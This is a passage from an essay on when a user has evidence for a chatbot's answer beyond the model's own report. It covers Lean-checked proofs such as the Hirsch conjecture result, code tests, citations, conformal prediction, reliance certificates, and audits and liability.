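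It is also often unclear whether anyone has promised the user an accurate answer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* describes the philosopher Katherine Hawley's example of someone who regularly brings too much lunch to work and a colleague who eats the leftovers. The colleague can rely on the leftovers but has no right to feel betrayed if there are none one day, unless the two have made a commitment by agreeing to eat together. Similarly, a user can rely on a chatbot's answers but has no right to feel betrayed by a wrong one unless its developer, or a professional who uses it, has committed to providing right answers. The same wrong dose is equally dangerous to a patient whether it comes from a chatbot or a pharmacist, but only the pharmacist has clearly accepted a duty to get it right.

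## Evidence for an answer that does not come from the model's own report

A patient has some reason to rely on a pharmacist's dose, however sure the pharmacist sounds, because the pharmacist has a duty to get it right. According to the argument's second premise, a chatbot user who can't check an answer has no similar reason to rely on it, because the model's own report is the only sign of whether the answer is good. Magnus supports something close to this premise by arguing that five ways people judge claims they find online all work badly for chatbots. His examples come from the ChatGPT of 2023, so some of his reasons may not apply to models that search the web and cite what they find.

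### Five ways of judging a source

People often believe a claim because it comes from an authority. Magnus says a chatbot can't be an authority because it models how people write about the world, not the world itself. A chatbot trained on everything written about chess might play well for a while, then make an illegal move or tell a story about Bobby Fischer. He adds that quoting real documents requires an ordinary database search, which a language model alone doesn't perform. Models with search now do this, and the documents they find may be authoritative even if the chatbot isn't, but that authority doesn't extend to anything the model adds.

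Style is normally some evidence of expertise, because people who learn to write like physicists usually learn some physics too. Models learn the style directly, so their style is not evidence of expertise in the same way, and searching does not change this.

Readers can also check whether an answer is plausible. ChatGPT once told Magnus that the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, which the name alone shows is wrong. Magnus accepts that users can reject absurd answers like this, but he doesn't treat plausibility as a reason to trust an answer, because he thinks chatbots don't distinguish guesses from assertions. That claim is too strong, since models' stated confidence does rise with their accuracy. But plausibility is still weak evidence that an answer is correct, because the models are trained to write plausible text.

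Another method is to check a source against what you already know. If a friend is right about everything you know on a subject, the friend probably knows more than you do, because it would be a coincidence if their knowledge ran out exactly where yours did. With a model, it would not be a coincidence, because obscure topics are where users tend to know least and models tend to be least accurate. ChatGPT answered Magnus well about inductive risk, a much-discussed topic, but badly about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, which appears in only a handful of papers. A model that searches may find those papers, but it has the same weakness on topics where a search finds nothing useful.

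The last method is to compare several sources. Magnus thinks asking several chatbots, or one chatbot several times, is little better than asking once. Models do often repeat their mistakes, and those that search may read the same wrong page. Magnus also asks why a user who consults traditional sources as well should consult the chatbot at all.

Finding an answer is often harder than checking it. Someone who has no idea how to factor 8,051 can confirm in a minute that it is 83 × 97. A lawyer who might have spent a day looking for a ruling can read it in an hour. In these cases, the chatbot proposes an answer and the evidence for it comes from the check.

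Magnus allows that there may be methods beyond his five. The table lists the main candidates, roughly from strongest to weakest.

| Evidence | What it supports | Main cost | What it can't reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof checker | The single answer | An expert must read the formal statement | Questions that nobody can state formally |
| Running code against tests | The single program, on inputs like those tested | Knowing the right results for the tests | Untested kinds of input |
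| Following citations | The single claim | Time, and enough skill to read the source | Facts that nobody has published |
| Conformal prediction | The average over similar questions | A stock of similar questions with known answers | New kinds of question |
| Reliance certificate | The stability of a single recommendation | About 30 extra queries | Mistakes the model makes consistently |
| Institutional backing | Mostly the average | Little for the user, a lot for the institution | Mistakes that nobody discovers |

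The second premise is false for any question where one of these sources gives the user good evidence. Proofs, tests and citations also count against a narrower version of the premise, that the model's report is the only evidence that differs from one answer to the next.

### Formal proofs and the Hirsch conjecture

Lean is a program for writing mathematical statements and proofs in a formal language. Its core, called the kernel, checks that every step of a proof follows from the rules. In November 2026, this kind of check gave mathematicians a reason to accept an AI system's answer to the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, a famous open problem.

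The conjecture is about flat-sided shapes in any number of dimensions. The diameter of such a shape is the fewest edges needed to travel between the two corners that are furthest apart. A cube has 3 dimensions, 6 faces and a diameter of 3. Hirsch asked whether a shape with *n* faces in *d* dimensions always has a diameter of at most *n* − *d*. Huiberts recounts in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that Francisco Santos disproved this in 2010 with a shape whose diameter was 5% over the limit.

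That left the question of whether some polynomial in *n* and *d*, such as *n*²*d*, is always large enough. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, Gil Kalai (2026) describes running an online collaboration on this question in 2010. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that no polynomial is always large enough.

Plausibility would not have helped anyone judge this answer. According to Huiberts, some researchers had expected the conjecture to be true and others false, and most wouldn't have bet either way. She writes that she hasn't looked at the proof but believes the result because it has a Lean certificate. She needs no confidence report from the model, and the certificate would support this result just as well if the model had failed on a thousand other problems.

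This support is narrow, however, because a certificate for a theorem doesn't automatically cover a model's statements about the theorem. For example, Huiberts adds that the smallest shape in the construction has so many dimensions that writing out the number would take about ten billion billion digits, but she attributes this figure to "the robot".

Anyone who accepts such a certificate still has to trust the checker. *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026) gives good reasons to trust Lean's kernel. It has only about 5,000 lines of code, so experts can inspect it, and it performs a single task without guesswork.

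The file must also prove the intended statement. *AXLE* (2026) points out that a Lean file can compile without doing so, for example because it adds a new axiom. Stricter tools compare the proof with a separate file that contains the statement, and allow only a few standard axioms. Readers of some proofs must trust more than these axioms. *Resolvent Components of Completely Normal Elements and the Morgan-Mullen Conjecture* (2026) lists what readers of its proof must trust, including two earlier results that it takes as axioms and the compiler that ran its largest computations outside the kernel.

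The bigger risk is that the formal statement doesn't mean what people intended. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) stresses that the kernel checks the proof, not whether the statement is the intended one. *h1* (2026) describes a problem by the mathematician Paul Erdős about the smallest triangle among a set of points. The formal version allowed triangles with a repeated corner, which always have zero area, so proving that version wouldn't have answered his question.

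Such mistakes are common. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) reports that AI audits found mistakes in 11 of 50 statements that people had written by hand and reviewed. It also reports that a public collection of 3,604 formal statements had needed 511 corrections by October 2026. According to *Formal Conjectures* (2026), the collection's maintainers regularly run AI provers on the statements, and these runs either solve a problem or expose a mistake to fix.

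Sometimes the original question is unclear. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that an AI system first solved one reading of a vaguely worded problem, but nobody was sure Erdős had meant that reading. A later proof settled the version that people on a discussion forum had agreed was the intended one.

In *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) argue that no machine can compare a formal statement with an informal question, even in principle. The machine would need the question in formal terms too, and someone would then have to check that translation. They conclude that the process always ends with a person's judgement.

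They seem right that no proof can settle the match, but a machine can still provide evidence about it, as the audits that found 11 mistakes did. A user who relied on such an audit would still need some reason to think it accurate, so the original problem remains on a smaller scale.

The amount of reading is small. For ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026, Kallel and El Louadi measured 20.6 megabytes of proofs and only 55.6 kilobytes of statements, a ratio of 379 to 1. But the statements relied on 218 definitions written specifically for them, and an expert has to compare each with the usual definition.

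One of the ten results disproved a conjecture by Alain Connes about infinite groups, and critics disputed whether the groups in the proof met a required condition. Kallel and El Louadi think the certificate couldn't settle this dispute, but they also say that the formal statement includes the condition and defines it in the standard way. If so, the kernel had already established that the groups meet it. *ICC property (T) groups without W*-superrigidity* (Zhou, 2026), which disproved the conjecture separately that month, also describes OpenAI's groups as having the required properties.

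A layperson can't read the formal statements and has to rely on someone who can. Kallel and El Louadi suggest that journals name the person who compared the formal statement with the intended one, which would at least tell the layperson whom they are relying on. No such check exists for most everyday questions. Lean could confirm that a dose follows from a patient's weight and a stated rule, but not that the rule is right for the drug.

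### Tests and citations

Running a program is a weaker check than proving it correct, but far more people can do it. Suppose a model writes a program to identify leap years, and the program treats every fourth year as one. A user could test all 199 years from 1901 to 2099 without finding a mistake, but the program would be wrong about 2100.

Tests support a more exact conclusion if they are a random sample of the cases the program will be used on. A program that fails in a share *f* of cases passes *n* such tests with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If *f* is 1% and *n* is 300, this is about 5%, so passing 300 random tests is good evidence of a failure rate below 1%. That rate is an average over inputs, so the user still can't be sure the program will work on the next one.

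The user also needs to know the right results for the tests. Asking the model to write the tests saves work but weakens the evidence, because the model may make the same mistake in the tests as in the program. A model that wrote the faulty leap-year program might well write a test that treats 2100 as a leap year.

Citations can be used for many more questions, including many about medicine and law. Karnatak and colleagues argue that adding citations isn't enough, because users must also be able to tell whether the source supports the specific claim and why the system chose it, and to challenge the answer if something is wrong. Users must also open the link, which most participants in the online experiment by Kim and colleagues never did.

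Suppose a patient asks how much of a drug is in a standard tablet, and the model answers 50 mg and links to the manufacturer's leaflet. If the patient opens the leaflet and finds 50 mg beside the right drug name, this is strong evidence for that one answer. The patient is then relying on the manufacturer for the figure, but still on the model for the choice of source. If the search missed a newer leaflet, reading the old one won't reveal that.

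Whether a check is worth making depends on the stakes. As before, suppose a right answer gains the user 1 unit and a wrong one loses *L*. Suppose also that a check always catches mistakes but reduces the gain by *c*. If the user would otherwise act on an answer with probability *p* of being right, the check prevents an average loss of (1 − *p*)*L*. With *p* at 90% and *L* at 5, it is worth making if *c* is less than 0.5. With *L* at 20, the user shouldn't act on the unchecked answer, so the check raises the average gain from zero to 0.9 − *c*.

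### Sets of answers with a guarantee

Where the user has nothing to run and no source to read, a statistical method called conformal prediction can still help. It gives the user a set of answers instead of one, and guarantees that the set contains the right answer with probability at least 1 − *a*, where the tester chooses *a*. The usual procedure has three steps:

1. Take *n* questions with known answers and record the confidence that the model gives to the right answer each time.
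2. Rank these figures from highest to lowest. The threshold is the figure in position *k*, where *k* is (*n* + 1)(1 − *a*), rounded up.
3. For a new question, keep every answer that gets at least that much confidence.

Suppose a tester has 19 such questions and sets *a* at 10%. Then *k* is 20 × 0.9 = 18, and the threshold is the second-lowest of the 19 figures, say 15%. If the model gives 70% to a tablet strength of 50 mg, 20% to 25 mg and 10% to 100 mg, the patient sees "50 mg or 25 mg". If it gives 92% to 50 mg, the patient sees only "50 mg".

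The guarantee holds because, if the new question resembles the 19 others, the confidence in its right answer is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. The set misses the right answer only when that confidence ranks 19th or 20th, so it contains the right answer 18 times in 20.

This works even if the model's confidence is badly exaggerated, because the threshold is set by checking the confidence figures against known answers. Poor figures make the sets larger, though, and a set that lists every possible answer is sure to contain the right one but doesn't help the patient.

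The guarantee holds only if new questions resemble the test questions. More precisely, the new question must be as likely as any test question to have appeared in any given position. If the patient asks about a kind of drug that the testers left out, or the developer changes the model, the guarantee no longer holds, and nothing in the set shows this.

Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies only to the average across questions, so the reference-class problem recurs. If nine questions in ten are about common drugs and the rest are about rare ones, sets that contain the right answer 98% of the time for common drugs and 18% of the time for rare ones still meet a 90% guarantee.

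The guarantee also doesn't apply separately to sets with a single answer, which look the most useful. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 sets contain a single answer, and 410 of those are right, while 490 of the 500 larger sets include the right answer. In total, 900 sets include the right answer, as guaranteed. But a user who acts only on single answers is right 82% of the time, which isn't quite enough when a mistake does five times as much harm as a success does good.

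A stricter guarantee requires more questions with known answers. A 99% guarantee requires at least 99, because with fewer the set would have to include every possible answer. When the sample is small, the threshold also depends heavily on which questions happen to be in it. For example, with 19 questions and a 90% guarantee, there is about a 5% chance that the threshold will produce sets that contain the right answer less than 77% of the time. The method also needs a list of possible answers, and for an open question the right one may not be on it.

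### The reliance certificate

Some questions have no known right answer, such as whether a laptop or a tablet is better for college students. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, 2026) proposes a "reliance certificate" for recommendations on such questions. The certificate records whether a model's choice between two options stays the same through four tiers of tests.

| Tier | What changes | Extra queries | Example |
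|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | 10 | The same question again |
| 1 | The wording, but not the decision | About 4 | Which is worse for college students? |
| 2 | The case becomes narrower | 8 | Engineering students |
| 3 | The case becomes broader or shifts | 8 | High-school students |

A recommendation gets the label "No Warrant" if the model's choice changes in tier 0 or 1, "Conditional" if it first changes in tier 2, "Basic" if it first changes in tier 3, and "Strong" if it never changes. The labels describe how widely the choice holds, not how likely it is to be right. "Conditional" may be the most useful label to a user because it comes with a specific fact to find out, such as whether the student is an engineer.

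On 100 questions, the number labelled "No Warrant" ranged from 25 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 81 for a small Llama model. Vardi and Sedoc tested the labels in several ways:

- Experts wrote or reviewed 40 more questions and decided in advance which label each deserved. The certificate gave the same label 30% to 60% of the time, depending on the model, when giving every question the same label would have scored 25%.
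- Where the experts preferred one option, the model had chosen it in every case that got a label above "No Warrant".
- People agreed more with one another on questions with stronger labels. The rank correlation ranged from 0.15 to 0.59 and was statistically significant for six of seven models.
- For five of the seven models, the labels and stated confidence together explained significantly more of the variation in this agreement than stated confidence alone.

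The certificate can show that a model's stated confidence is unfounded. Two models reported 100% confidence when asked whether a musician does better to sell 100 tickets in a 100-seat venue or 750 in a 1,000-seat one, but their choices changed when the testers repeated and reworded the question.

These results are promising, but none of them measures accuracy directly. The perfect match with the experts' choices comes closest, but it covers only 30 questions, many of which models might have got right anyway. Agreement among people is a poor measure of whether an answer is true. For example, participants split 12 to 10 on whether an electric car or a train uses less energy per person, even though evidence can answer that question.

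A model that makes the same mistake every time will also pass every tier. Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge that a "stubborn" model could earn "Strong" for everything, and they advise organisations to check for stubbornness before using a model. The certificate therefore shares the main weakness of agreement among samples, though it tests a much wider range of questions. It can also be too strict, because a single change fails a tier. A model that makes the same choice 95% of the time has only a 60% chance of doing so ten times in a row.

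### Instruments and institutions

People reasonably rely on a thermometer even though it doesn't indicate how confident to be in each reading. Its maker has compared it with known temperatures and states how far off it may be, and it measures the same thing in the same way every day. Magnus quotes the sociologist Harry Collins's rule that nobody should treat an instrument as a participant in social knowledge without a reason they could explain clearly. That reason is easy to explain for a thermometer used to measure temperature. Certification, audit and liability might each provide part of such a reason for a chatbot.

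A certifier could test a model and publish its error rate, as thermometer makers do for their products. This would require almost nothing of the user. But the rate would apply only to the version and the kinds of question tested, and a chatbot changes more often than a thermometer and has to answer a much wider range of questions. Marchal and colleagues also want developers to demonstrate their systems' competence, but as part of a wider framework that includes technical systems for tracing where information came from.

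An audit can handle the variety of questions better, because auditors can sample the answers users actually receive. By the same calculation as for programs, 300 random answers without a serious mistake would be good evidence that fewer than 1% contain one. But the auditors must be able to recognise mistakes, and the result is still an average, so a patient with an unusual prescription learns little from it.

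Magnus compares chatbots with Wikipedia, which people came to accept partly because it adopted policies that made misinformation harder to introduce. He doubts that developers could change chatbots in a similar way, since further training only adjusts the same network, and he isn't sure they would want to. Audits partly avoid the technical problem because they check the network's output without changing the network. Liability could make developers more willing to act.

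Suppose a developer earns 10 cents from each answer and promises to pay $100 for each wrong answer. It makes money only if fewer than one answer in 1,000 leads to a payment, so the promise is evidence that the answers are accurate. The evidence is weaker if users miss most mistakes. If they notice only one in ten, the developer can be wrong almost 1% of the time and still profit.

Compensation can also make it reasonable for a user to act on an answer without making the answer more likely to be right. If the loss from a mistake is 20 times the gain from a success, the user needs about a 95% chance that the answer is right. If the developer repays 80% of the loss, the user's loss falls to 4 times the gain, and the chance needed falls to 80%. This works for losses that money can make good, such as a lost filing fee, but not for the harm from a wrong dose.
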